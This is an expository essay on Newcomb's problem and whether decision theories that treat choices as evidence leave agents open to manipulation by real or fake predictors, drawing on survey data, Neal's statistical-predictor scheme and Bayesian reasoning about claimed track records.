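# Newcomb-like problems and the charge that they invite manipulation

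## Newcomb's problem and three ways a predictor might manipulate you

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what the world is like. The payoff of each choice depends on someone's earlier prediction of what the agent would choose. A Newcomb-like problem is any decision in which the agent's choice is evidence about a state of the world that the choice does not cause, usually a prediction of the agent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines the class in nearly the same way.

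Some people who discuss Newcomb-like problems suspect that the problems invite fraud. Their complaint is that an agent who lets predictions guide her choices will obey anyone who claims to have predicted her, and that a predictor with real powers could empty her bank account without lying. Whether they are right depends on which theory of choice the agent follows and on what the other party does, so this section starts with the original problem and the theories.

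### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. Wolpert and Benford (2010) report in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* that he would have taken the single box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Benford had worked with Newcomb and often discussed the problem with him. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of the problem in 1969, and Martin Gardner introduced it to a wide audience in his *Scientific American* column.

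In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before you arrived, a predictor with an excellent record forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she forecast that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she forecast that you would take both. In Nozick's version, she also left it empty if she expected you to choose at random. You know all of this when you choose.

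| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states the assumptions of Newcomb's problem in unusual detail. The contents of the boxes cannot change once the predictor has filled them, and you have ample time to think afterwards. Your evidence about the set-up and the predictor's accuracy is strong enough that you ignore the chance of being mistaken. You care only about the money you take home from this one episode, not about later rounds or the predictor's wealth. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could be in such a position.

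### Two theories that disagree, and a third

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Nothing you do now can move money into or out of the opaque box, so a follower of CDT compares the two choices within each column of the table. Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the box is full, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is empty. It is $1,000 better in each column, so decision theorists say it dominates one-boxing. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever p is, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

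The two-boxer fully expects to find the opaque box empty and to go home with $1,000, but she thinks that leaving the $1,000 behind would only have made things worse. Nozick made this point in a reply to readers' letters, which Gardner printed in his column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), to correct the easy mistake of thinking that she is trying to outwit the predictor.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act that has the highest expected value conditional on your performing it. Here accuracy matters a great deal. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, the same for either choice. Then the two options are worth:

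- one-boxing: R × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. If R is the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005. An EDT agent is therefore indifferent when the predictor is right 50.05% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and one-boxes at any higher accuracy.

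For a small prize s and a large prize M, the threshold is 1/2 + s/(2M), so if the large prize is cut from $1 million to $1,200, the predictor has to be right almost 92% of the time. The calculation also assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last. Nozick noticed this assumption in letters from readers who had worked out the same cutoff.

R is the chance that the predictor is right given your choice and everything else you know, so a good track record is not enough to establish it. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes and that a predictor forecasts "both" for everybody. She is right 99% of the time, yet every one-boxer finds an empty box. Or suppose, as a commenter did in *Is Omega Impossible?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the predictor asks people what they will do and believes them. She may well beat chance, but your best course is to promise to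 take one box and then take both, because once you know what you told her, your actual choice is no further evidence about what she forecast.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reduce the difference between CDT and EDT to a single term. Let K be a possible state of the things your act cannot causally influence. Under both theories, you score an act A by averaging its value over the possible states K. Under EDT, you weight each state by Pr(K | A), its probability given that you do A. Under CDT, you weight it by Pr(K), the probability you assign to it without supposing anything about your act. In Newcomb's problem, K is whether the opaque box is full.

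Nozick used an example to show why the evidential weights might be the wrong ones. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for that disease also inclines its carriers towards scholarship. The son would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a professional baseball player. He chooses baseball because choosing scholarship would be evidence that he carries the gene, even though his choice cannot affect whether he does. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", but he cautioned that a clear verdict in an easy case does not by itself require the same verdict in a similar but harder one.

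Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, hold that the relevant difference between a predictor and a disease is that the predictor models your reasoning. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule that you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it. An accurate predictor has already modelled the FDT agent's procedure, so she reasons that the box is very probably full if her procedure yields "one box" and very probably empty if it yields "both", and she takes one box. She would still choose the academic life in Nozick's example, as a CDT agent would. Critics of the theory include Schwarz, who calls some of its other recommendations "insane".

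### How people divide

Philosophers have not settled Newcomb's problem. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, describe the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asked around 2,000 philosophers 100 questions. Of the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39.03% chose two boxes, 31.19% chose one box and 30.81% gave some other answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. The percentages add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

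Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a tabulation on LessWrong, 73% of the 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. By contrast, of the first 148 of Gardner's correspondents who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while the rest proposed some form of cheating or rejected the terms of the problem. People who write to a magazine about a puzzle aren't a representative sample of the public. Still, one-boxing has a substantial following both inside and outside philosophy, and if one-boxers really were easy to manipulate, that would be a serious objection to the view.

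### The charge in three forms

An agent is "easy prey" if others can exploit it. Exploitation here means that another party predictably gains from an agent who could have chosen to lose nothing but didn't. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 does worse than a one-boxer who leaves with a million, but nobody has exploited her, since she gained $1,000 and the predictor lost it. A robber with a gun does not exploit his victim in this sense, because the victim has no option that avoids a loss. The winner of a fair bet does not exploit the loser either, because nobody could have counted on the winner's gain.

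**An impostor lies about having predicted you.** *Is Omega Impossible?* raises this concern about artificial agents, using the forum's usual name for the predictor, Omega. The poster worried that an agent built to believe a real Omega would also believe people pretending to be Omega, who are far more common. Stage magicians routinely produce signed cards from sealed envelopes, and the poster thought 100 correct predictions out of 100 were "pathetic" evidence that no trick is involved.

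Such a person could make money by asking you for $100 and saying that yesterday he paid $10,000 into the account of everyone he predicted would agree. If you believe him, you are in a Newcomb-like problem, and the reasoning that leads people to take one box leads them to hand over the $100. In fact he has paid nobody, and the mistake is believing him. A commenter in the thread made a similar point, replying that nobody proposes to build an AI that cannot recognise a con man. Suspicion can also be a reason to take one box, and the poster would do so because he expects a trick. If a conjuror can slip the million in or out after you choose, your choice does cause the contents, and a CDT agent should take one box too.

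**A real predictor takes your money by predicting accurately, and doesn't need to lie.** In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins a dollar from the other if the sides match, and loses a dollar if they differ. A matcher who foresees her opponent's side with 99% accuracy wins 98 cents a round on average, and she exploits any opponent who keeps playing when he could walk away. Doubting her doesn't protect him, because she is as accurate as she claims. He needs to value the game in a way that accounts for the link between the side he shows and the side she foresaw. CDT seems to be the vulnerable theory here, since its followers treat the forecast as fixed and don't count their own choice as evidence about it.

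**A truthful predictor steers you by choosing what to tell you.** The simplest example is a LessWrong post from February 2010, *my fundamental question about omega*. Omega, a perfect predictor that never lies, appears and tells you that it predicts you will give it $5. You get nothing for paying, and the only pressure to pay is the thought that refusing would make a perfect predictor wrong.

More money is at stake in LessWrong's *termite dilemma*, also called XOR Blackmail. A predictor who is greedy but known to be completely honest writes to the owner of an apartment complex. She says that exactly one of two things is true: either the owner will pay her $1,000, or the building already has a terrible termite infestation, which she did not cause. An infestation would cost $1,000,000 to control. An EDT agent pays because paying is evidence that the building has no infestation, although paying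 doesn't affect whether there is one. CDT and FDT agents do not pay. The predictor influences people by choosing whom to write to and what to say, without making false statements or needing to fake her powers.

These cases need separate answers because a defence that works in one can fail in another. Doubting strangers protects you from the man who wants $100, but not from the matcher or the letter-writer, whom you have good reason to believe. Refusing to treat your choices as evidence about anyone's forecast saves you the $100 and the letter-writer's $1,000, but it lets the matcher profit from you. An EDT agent who knows the matcher's record stays out of that game because she has a 99% chance of losing whichever side she shows, but she still pays when the letter about the termites arrives.

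## Separating what a thought experiment stipulates from what it asks

Every verdict so far rests on stipulations that the reader must take as given: the predictor has an excellent record, the money cannot move, the letter-writer never lies. The reader's task is to work out what an agent who believed these stipulations should do. Whether anyone should believe them is a separate question, and much of the suspicion that Newcomb-like problems invite fraud comes from confusing the two questions.

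Decision theorists stipulate facts to isolate one factor, as a chemist does by holding the temperature constant. CDT and EDT agree in most everyday decisions because an act that is good evidence of a good outcome usually also helps to cause it. Revising for an exam, for example, makes you more likely to pass and is also evidence that you will, so we cannot tell from watching someone revise whether she cares about the causal relation or the evidential one. In Newcomb's problem, your choice is strong evidence about what is in the opaque box but has no effect on it, so the two theories recommend different choices. If two people with the same beliefs and the same desire for money choose differently in this problem, they must be following different principles.

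### What the conditions rule out

Neal lists thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. Several exclude motives unrelated to the dispute. For instance, the limit to a single episode rules out taking one box to build a reputation, a motive a CDT agent could approve of. He also requires that the participants not all be perfectly rational, because perfectly rational people would all choose alike and predicting them would take no skill.

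Two conditions matter most for the charge of manipulation. One is that participants have strong evidence for the whole set-up, including the predictor's accuracy. The other is that nothing else a participant knows should change her probability that the forecast is correct, given the choice she makes. Let C be the event that the forecast is correct, A₁ and A₂ the acts of taking one box and taking both, B everything the participant knows, and R the predictor's accuracy. Then:

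Pr(C | A₁ & B) = Pr(C | A₂ & B) = R

The R on the right describes the predictor's record with people in general. The probabilities on the left belong to one particular person, who knows where she studied, what mood she is in and how her deliberation has gone so far. Under this condition, R still holds for her. EDT agents weigh outcomes by their own probabilities, so the usual argument for taking one box fails without this condition.

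Authors can break the condition without noticing. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) about a game-show oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time. A philosophy graduate student says on stage that Cassandra asked her only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. Her classmates have just scoffed at a contestant who took one box. She takes both and finds the opaque box empty. She could have worked out beforehand that it was empty, since she knew which group Cassandra had put her in and how its members choose. Her choice added no evidence, so an EDT agent in her place would also take both boxes, even though the story seems to mock two-boxers. A commenter in *Is Omega Impossible?* similarly argued that if you know Omega judged you by your internet writings, and that those writings imply you will take one box, you are free to take both.

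A reader can reasonably object that a stipulation is arbitrary or that it conflicts with another. Neal finds Nozick's rule that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random arbitrary, and compares it to a rule against using logarithms while thinking. But he also shows what goes wrong without a rule of this kind. Suppose that half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, each using a random device. A predictor who can tell the groups apart forecasts "one box" for the first group and "both" for the second, and is right 80% of the time. A member of the first group who knows all this can deduce that her forecast is "one box". The forecast is certain to be correct if her device comes up "one box" and certain to be wrong if it comes up "both", so the condition of 80% accuracy fails for her whichever choice she makes.

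Objecting to a stipulation is different from quietly replacing it. One commenter in *Is Omega Impossible?* compared people who plan to trick Omega with someone who responds to the trolley dilemma by saying that he always carries a grenade and would blow up the track. The dilemma stipulates that sacrificing one man is the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley, so his answer doesn't address whether to make that sacrifice.

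### From the puzzle to the street

A verdict on Newcomb's problem, whether to take one box or both, applies only to an agent who is sure of the facts the problem stipulates. A physics student who calculates the speed of a sledge on a frictionless slope hasn't agreed that real hills are frictionless. Similarly, someone who would take one box from a predictor she knows to be accurate hasn't agreed that strangers who claim to be accurate are telling the truth. Critics who say that one-boxers will pay anyone who claims to be a predictor ignore the condition that the agent is sure the predictor is accurate.

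In the puzzle, a man asks for $100 and says that he paid $10,000 yesterday to everyone he predicted would agree, and the author stipulates that his forecasts are nearly always right. If a man on the street says this about his own forecasts, it is only a claim. An EDT agent gains by paying him only if her agreeing makes the $10,000 more probable by over one percentage point, since $100 is 1% of $10,000. The puzzle's author settles how much more probable it becomes, but on the street she has to estimate this from what she knows about people who say such things.

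People sometimes take a claim as if it were a stipulation. In an experiment that Neal describes, Shafir and Tversky (1992) had 40 participants answer several dozen questions about games of cooperation. They then told the participants that a program recently developed at MIT had studied their answers and predicted their next choice, though no such program existed. One box held 20 points. The other held 250 points if the program had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. The experimenters also said that 92% of those who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, against 17% of those who took both. Sixty-five per cent of the participants took only the second box.

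In this experiment, a real impostor did well, but the stakes were about a dollar and the session lasted about 40 minutes, so few participants had much reason to investigate. The result also doesn't show that one-boxers are more gullible than two-boxers. The participants who took both boxes may have believed in the program just as firmly, because a two-boxer takes both whether or not she believes in it.

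Four questions help to keep a puzzle and a real encounter apart. The table applies them to three cases from the previous section.

| | Newcomb's problem | The man who asks for $100 | The letter about termites |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the author stipulate? | The predictor's accuracy, the payoffs and the fixed contents of the boxes | That he is lying | That the writer predicts well and is completely honest |
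| What does the agent know? | Everything except the forecast | That a stranger says he has predicted her | That either she will pay or the building has termites, but not both |
| How does she know it? | From evidence strong enough to set doubt aside | From his word | From a writer she knows to be honest |
| What does the claimant gain? | Nothing | $100 from everyone who believes him | $1,000 from everyone who pays |

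In the case of the $100, the agent's mistake is a false belief, and a false belief can lead a follower of any theory to lose money. A CDT agent who believes that a stranger's machine turns $100 into $10,000 will also hand over her $100. In the letter case, however, the EDT owner who pays has made no mistake about the writer. The verdict that she pays assumes that the writer is honest, so pointing out that real letter-writers lie does not defend EDT. Likewise, doubting the opponent's accuracy does not defend CDT in matching pennies, where that accuracy is assumed.

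### Are the stipulations defective?

A more serious objection is that nobody could satisfy all the stipulations at once, so a verdict on Newcomb's problem would not apply to any possible situation. *Is Omega Impossible?* illustrates this worry with a puzzle that assumes 2 + 2 = 5. We can prove anything from that assumption, and Newcomb's problem might hide a contradiction that is harder to spot.

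Commenters replied that an infallible predictor isn't needed. One pointed to the forum's wiki, which describes a psychologist who predicts people with 65% accuracy and runs Newcomb trials. At that accuracy, an EDT agent expects $650,000 from taking one box and $351,000 from taking both.

The poster also argued that problems about Omega are "(nearly) useless" because impostors far outnumber real Omegas. A commenter answered that even if every claimed Omega in practice is a con man, a real Omega is still an edge case for the theory, and an algorithm that might decide the future of the universe "should not break down on edge cases". Another commenter described the Omega problems as idealised tests and said nobody poses them to prepare for meeting Omega.

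The edge-case reply answers the complaint that predictors are rare. Software testers feed a program inputs that no customer would type, and a crash still counts as a bug. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint that predictors are impossible, because a program isn't faulty for mishandling an input that cannot exist. The reply therefore needs a consistent description of the edge case, and several philosophers have doubted that there is one.

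Neal collects statements about Newcomb's problem, including J. L. Mackie's 1977 claim that no conceivable situation fits everything we naturally take the problem to specify. Mackie also thought it pointless to ask what you should do if your past character has already determined your choice, though he held this less firmly for cases where your character only influences your choice and the predictor sometimes errs.

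Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that the problem's description does not settle the answer. He read "highly accurate" as meaning that the predictor is right about most people, and a predictor who forecasts "both" for everyone would meet that standard in a population of two-boxers. Neal responds by stipulating the accuracy separately for people who take one box and people who take both. This answers Levi's objection by removing the ambiguity in the wording.

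José Luis Bermúdez was not convinced that Mackie had covered every possibility, but in 2018 he asked for a fully described decision problem, with a convincing explanation of how a rational person could come to hold the probabilities the puzzle requires. This challenge is harder to meet because rewording the puzzle isn't enough.

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, goes further and calls the puzzle a pseudo-problem with no right choice. He follows Richard Jeffrey, a leading theorist of evidential decision-making, who gave up his earlier view of the puzzle and denied in a 2004 book that it was a genuine decision problem. Jeffrey compared it to Escher's staircase, where climbing continuously brings you back to where you started.

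To explain the illusion, Slezak uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If you play against an exact twin for the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with taking both boxes as defection, your twin does whatever you do. You can therefore get only $1,000,000, if you each take one box, or $1,000, if you each take two. The dominance argument compares these outcomes with ones that cannot happen. Slezak thinks the predictor plays the twin's part, which makes the puzzle a disguised game against yourself. To choose well, you have to work out what the predictor forecast, but that depends on the choice you are trying to make.

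He also rejects the usual explanation of the predictor's success, that an earlier state of your brain causes both the forecast and your decision. If any time passes between that state and the decision, you could change your mind, and the predictor could be wrong. The only state that matters is the one at the moment of decision, and the forecast came before that. He concludes that we should accept the link between forecast and decision as magical, as it is meant to be in the story, and stop looking for a mechanism.

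This argument has force against a predictor who cannot err. But the demon in Slezak's own statement of the puzzle is right 95% of the time, so people do sometimes make a choice it didn't predict. A forecaster can correctly predict most people's choices from what they were like an hour earlier, just as we can often predict what a friend will order in a restaurant. The charge of circularity also weakens if the predictor can err, because you can work out what she probably forecast without knowing your own choice for certain.

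### A predictor who works from statistics

Neal offers his scenarios as an answer to Bermúdez. His predictor, who has no unusual powers, sorts people into categories by ordinary facts about them, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These four facts yield 16 categories. It would be a coincidence if exactly the same share of people took one box in each, and any differences help her predict what people will choose.

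His simplest example divides people into two categories. The first contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members would take one box. The second contains the other 20%, and 55% of its members would take one box. One-boxers are then 4% + 11% = 15% of the population. If the predictor forecasts "both" for everyone in the first category and "one box" for everyone in the second, she is right about 11 in every 15 one-boxers (73%) and 76 in every 85 two-boxers (89%). She can make the two rates equal by also forecasting "one box" for a random 13.9% of the first category. Her accuracy is then 77% for both kinds of chooser, far above the 50.05% beyond which EDT and CDT recommend different choices.

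The hard part is finding out how people in each category choose. The predictor can't rely on asking them, since people often act differently when real money is at stake. So she stages the game for a sample of people, persuades them that she already predicts with some accuracy R, and watches what they do. Neal suggests that she might bribe others to pose as past participants. If the choices she observes don't allow accuracy R, she tries a lower figure on new people, until the accuracy she claims matches the accuracy she can achieve. She can then run the game honestly, though she may have to fake the evidence for the first few participants.

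Neal's honest predictor therefore starts by deceiving the people in the trial sample. They believe what later participants believe, on evidence that may look just as good, but their belief is false. This doesn't undermine the thought experiment, which is about the later participants. But anyone who received such an offer in real life would have to consider which group they were in.

The scheme must also satisfy the condition on private knowledge. If you know the categories, which one you are in, and how often the predictor forecasts "one box" for people in it, then, like Cassandra's student, you learn nothing more about the forecast from your choice. If you don't know your own category, perhaps because it depends on a gene variant, the condition holds exactly.

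Neal calculates many cases in between for a predictor with 70% accuracy. Suppose one category holds 80% of people, and you know which category you are in but have no idea how its members choose. You should then put the chance of a correct forecast at about 72% if you are in the large category and 63% if you are in the small one. If you instead have a trait that the predictor ignores and only a fifth of people share, the figure falls to 56%. In the most lopsided case in his tables, you already have fairly strong views about how people in each category behave, and the forecast has a 77% chance of being correct if you take one box and a 29% chance if you take both. The condition fails in that case, but the two theories still disagree, since an EDT agent would expect about $769,000 from one box and $714,000 from both.

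Neal accepts that private knowledge is the biggest threat to his scheme, and that the predictor should keep her categories secret. He doesn't expect anyone to run the scheme, for practical, ethical and financial reasons, but his purpose only requires that we can easily imagine it. I think he has fairly clearly met the demand for a mechanism, but a sceptic could still doubt that a thoughtful person would see herself as typical after hours of private argument.

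The scheme cannot deliver near-perfect accuracy. Neal thinks that would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and in that case he would take one box.

### Why Neal takes both boxes, and the one-boxer's answer

Neal would take both boxes if the predictor were statistical. He argues for this in stages, moving from an easy case to the hard one. He starts with the smoking lesion, a descendant of Nozick's scholar's gene example. Susan enjoys smoking and believes that it doesn't cause cancer, and that the two go together only because a lesion tends to produce both. Nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke.

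Defenders of EDT usually agree too, and explain it by the "tickle defence". The lesion gives Susan a craving, and because she can feel it, she already has the evidence that she has the lesion before she decides. Smoking adds nothing to that evidence. Neal removes the tickle by supposing that everyone has an equally strong desire to smoke and that the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. Arif Ahmed, whose 2014 book defends EDT, calls such a lesion absurd, because a lesion that causes smoking must also cause it in people who have never heard of the link with cancer. But we can imagine a population in which everybody has heard of the link. Susan's decision is then real evidence about her health, and Neal still thinks she should smoke.

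His next stage is an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. She fills every opaque box if most people would take one box, and leaves every box empty if most would take both. Suppose you know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, think the two equally likely, and regard yourself as typical. If you take one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority becomes:

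(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

An EDT agent takes one box, because doing so is evidence that the boxes are full. But everyone's opaque box holds the same amount, so those who take both always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

For the standard problem, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, ancestry and reading. The predictor is 80% accurate, using a source you don't know, perhaps church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal argues that if you knew how your choice was connected with her forecast, you would see that you should take both boxes, whatever the connection was. You should therefore take both even when you don't know the connection. He suspects that people take one box because, unlike a lesion, which is either present or absent, the possible causes are too many to picture.

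The one-boxer can reject the last step. John Pollock made a similar argument in 2010, in which the predictor bases its prediction on a gene and you can take a test for it. Whichever variant the test showed, you would take both boxes, so you should take both without the test. Ahmed answers that the test changes the problem. Your choice is evidence of what is in the box before the test but not after it, so the right choice may differ. To assume that losing this evidence makes no difference is to assume that EDT is false. Neal replies with a version of the smoking case in which Susan can pay a small sum to learn whether she has the lesion. An EDT agent would apparently pay and then smoke whatever the result, which Neal finds clearly irrational. Ahmed and Neal accept the same facts about the predictor but disagree about whether the evidence an act provides is a reason to perform it.

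The one-boxer can also appeal to how much each group wins. Two-boxers always do better than one-boxers in the impersonal game, which makes it a strong case for taking both boxes. But in the town, where forecasts are individual, one-boxers receive $800,000 on average and two-boxers $201,000. Someone who judges a choice by how well the people who make it do can therefore take both boxes in the impersonal game and one box in the town. Neal would reply that the two-boxers' lower winnings are caused by whatever the predictor picked up on, as a smoker's cancer is caused by the lesion, and not by their choice. He rejects this "argument from riches" for realistic cases, though he admits that it is "at least somewhat troubling".

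## Deciding how far to believe someone who claims to predict you

Neal and Ahmed disagree about an agent who is already sure that the predictor is accurate. Outside a thought experiment, someone who meets a person claiming to predict her first has to decide how likely it is that he has predicted anything. Her answer is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, which she can combine with the payoffs like any other probability.

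### How much belief it takes

A simple model illustrates the calculation. Let q be your credence that the claimant is a real predictor, who is right with probability R whichever choice you make. If he isn't, he is an impostor who leaves the opaque box empty for everyone and keeps the $1,000 you leave behind. That $1,000 was yours to begin with, since an impostor who put up his own money could never make a profit. Assume for now that your choice is no evidence about whether he is an impostor. Under EDT, the two options are worth:

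- one-boxing: q × R × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: $1,000 + q × (1 − R) × $1,000,000

One-boxing is worth more when

q > 1,000 / ((2R − 1) × 1,000,000)

| Accuracy of a real predictor (R) | Credence above which an EDT agent takes one box |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10% |
| 0.9 | 0.13% |
| 0.77 | 0.19% |
| 0.6 | 0.5% |
| 0.51 | 5% |

These thresholds are low, and to that extent the critics are right. An EDT agent can be 99.8% sure that a man who claims 99% accuracy is a fraud and still leave her $1,000 with him. She isn't being credulous, because the prize is a thousand times the stake. A CDT agent would also pay $1,000 for a lottery ticket with one chance in 500 of winning a million. With the predictor, however, a CDT agent keeps her $1,000 at every value of q if she is certain that her choice cannot affect the contents of the box. An FDT agent makes the same calculation as the EDT agent if a real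 predictor would work by modelling her reasoning.

The threshold rises when the prize is smaller. For the man who asks for $100 against a supposed prize of $10,000, the threshold is a credence of about 1% in his claim if he says he is 99% accurate, and 5% if he says he is 60% accurate.

Few strangers who claim to predict you deserve even a tenth of a per cent credence. Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction is beyond present technology and that nobody will run his statistical scheme, and the claimant would also have to be willing to give away a million dollars. So before she has heard any evidence, a sensible EDT agent refuses, like everybody else, because she thinks the claimant is almost certainly lying.

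### What a track record proves

A claimant will usually offer evidence, most obviously a list of past successes. Suppose he shows you 100 previous participants, all of whom he apparently predicted correctly. Suppose also that, before seeing this record, you put the probability that he is a real predictor with 99% accuracy at one in a million, and the probability that he is a fraud whose accomplices pose as past participants at one in a thousand. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to the possibility that he is merely guessing.

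| Explanation | Prior probability | Chance of 100 successes out of 100 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real predictor, 99% accurate | 0.000001 | 0.366 | 0.000000366 |
| Fraud with planted winners | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Guesser | about 0.999 | about 10⁻³⁰ | negligible |

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that he is real are the ratio of the products in the last column, 0.000000366 to 0.001, or about 0.00037 to 1. Your credence should therefore be about 0.037%, a little over a third of the 0.10% you would need.

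The record has raised your credence more than three-hundredfold because it has eliminated the guessers, but it has not eliminated the frauds. It even counts slightly in their favour, because a fraud can arrange a perfect score every time, while a 99% predictor has only a 37% chance of getting all 100 trials right. A longer perfect record would favour fraud more, since someone who errs once in a hundred is very unlikely to get 1,000 out of 1,000. A clever fraud would plant a few failures. If he matched the error rate of a real predictor, the record would leave the odds of real predictor to fraud unchanged at one to a thousand.

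The result depends heavily on the priors. If you thought real predictors were only three times as common, the same 100 successes would take you just past the threshold. Nobody has good data on how common they are, so you can't use the calculation to decide what to do when you meet someone who claims to be one. It does show that the number of successes matters less than who vouches for them.

An honest record can mislead too, because the predictor's accuracy with others may not apply to you. Neal points out that a predictor who is right 90% of the time might do badly with an unusual tenth of the population, and you might be in that tenth. It is harder to believe that you are in the 0.01% whom a 99.99% predictor gets wrong. You also need the successes broken down by choice, to rule out a predictor who forecasts that everybody will take both boxes.

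### Frauds who move the money

In *Why Bayesians should two-box in a one-shot*, a LessWrong post, Phil Goetz argues that no finite record of successes can justify complete certainty that Omega is always right, so you must weigh that record against everything you know about causation. You have seen far more events in which the future did not affect the past than correct predictions by Omega. Goetz concludes that you should be more confident that your choice cannot change what is in the boxes than that Omega has predicted you correctly, and that you should therefore take both boxes unless the prize is many orders of magnitude larger.

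The two records are compatible, contrary to this argument. A predictor who studies your character beforehand can be right about you without backward causation, so evidence that causes precede their effects is not evidence against her. Goetz accepts that you should take one box from a perfect predictor. To show the problem with the argument, one commenter imagined a machine that combines a perfect predictor with a little random noise. If the noise makes the machine wrong one time in a million, an EDT agent's expected winnings from taking one box fall by a dollar, which is hardly a reason to take both.

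Goetz's comparison does matter for CDT, whose followers need to know whether their choice affects the contents. Another commenter asked him how likely it was that Omega cheats by switching the contents the instant you announce your choice. Let t be your credence that the claimant does this, filling the box if you take only that one and emptying it if you take both. A CDT agent then takes one box when t × 1,000,000 > 1,000, which means t must be above 0.1%. Everything we have observed about causation suggests that the chance of an effect running backwards in time is far smaller than that, but it doesn't rule out a trick such as a box with a false bottom.

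In a 2004 passage that Neal discusses, McKay similarly asked whether someone facing an apparently perfect predictor might conclude that their own action influences the prediction. She decided that backwards causation "brings in a whole host of new problems" and turned to the possibility of cheating. Price and Liu make the general point in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (2018) that if declining the $1,000 causes the predictor to have placed the million in the box, CDT agrees with EDT that you should decline it.

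The two kinds of fraud can therefore produce identical records and yet call for opposite choices.

| If the claimant is certainly... | Opaque box if you take only that one | Opaque box if you take both | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a real predictor, 99% accurate | full 99% of the time | empty 99% of the time | one box | both |
| a fraud with planted winners | empty | empty | both | both |
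| a fraud who switches the contents | full | empty | one box | one box |

Suppose your prior that you are facing a fraud who switches the contents is one in 100,000, and that a fraud who plants winners is a hundred times more likely. After 100 successes out of 100, your credence that you are facing a switcher should be about 1%. A CDT agent would then take one box, giving up $1,000 for an expected $9,900, even if she didn't believe in prediction at all.

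Whether she should believe in switchers depends on what the claimant wants. A stage magician with a rich sponsor might hand over a million to preserve the illusion. A stranger who keeps whatever you leave behind has no such motive, and if he has built a secret compartment, he probably uses it to take money out.

### How people respond to a claimed predictor

Experimenters have tested how people treat such claims, usually by inventing a predictor, as Shafir and Tversky did with their supposed program from MIT. To address the suspicion that the program might change its guess, they had participants tell the person in charge what they preferred before pressing a key to see the points.

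An EDT agent in that position needed a credence of only about 11% in the success rates the experimenters quoted to justify taking one box. If the rates were true, taking only the second box was worth 92% of 250 points, or 230, and taking both was worth 20 + 17% of 250, or 62.5. If instead the contents had nothing to do with her choice, taking one box gave her 20 fewer points than taking both. The threshold is therefore 20 / (0.75 × 250).

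The claim was false but not absurd. Neal reports that Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers from their earlier answers. He thinks these figures are probably too high, because the experimenters chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) discusses "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something they know they cannot. Some participants may have thought this way, but a participant who believed the experimenters and reasoned evidentially would also have taken only one box.

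Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, told online participants that an AI system had predicted their choice, but made no claim about its accuracy. This makes their study closer to meeting a stranger with no track record. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if the system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The money was real. The system didn't actually predict anything, and in the first study it "predicted" one box for everybody.

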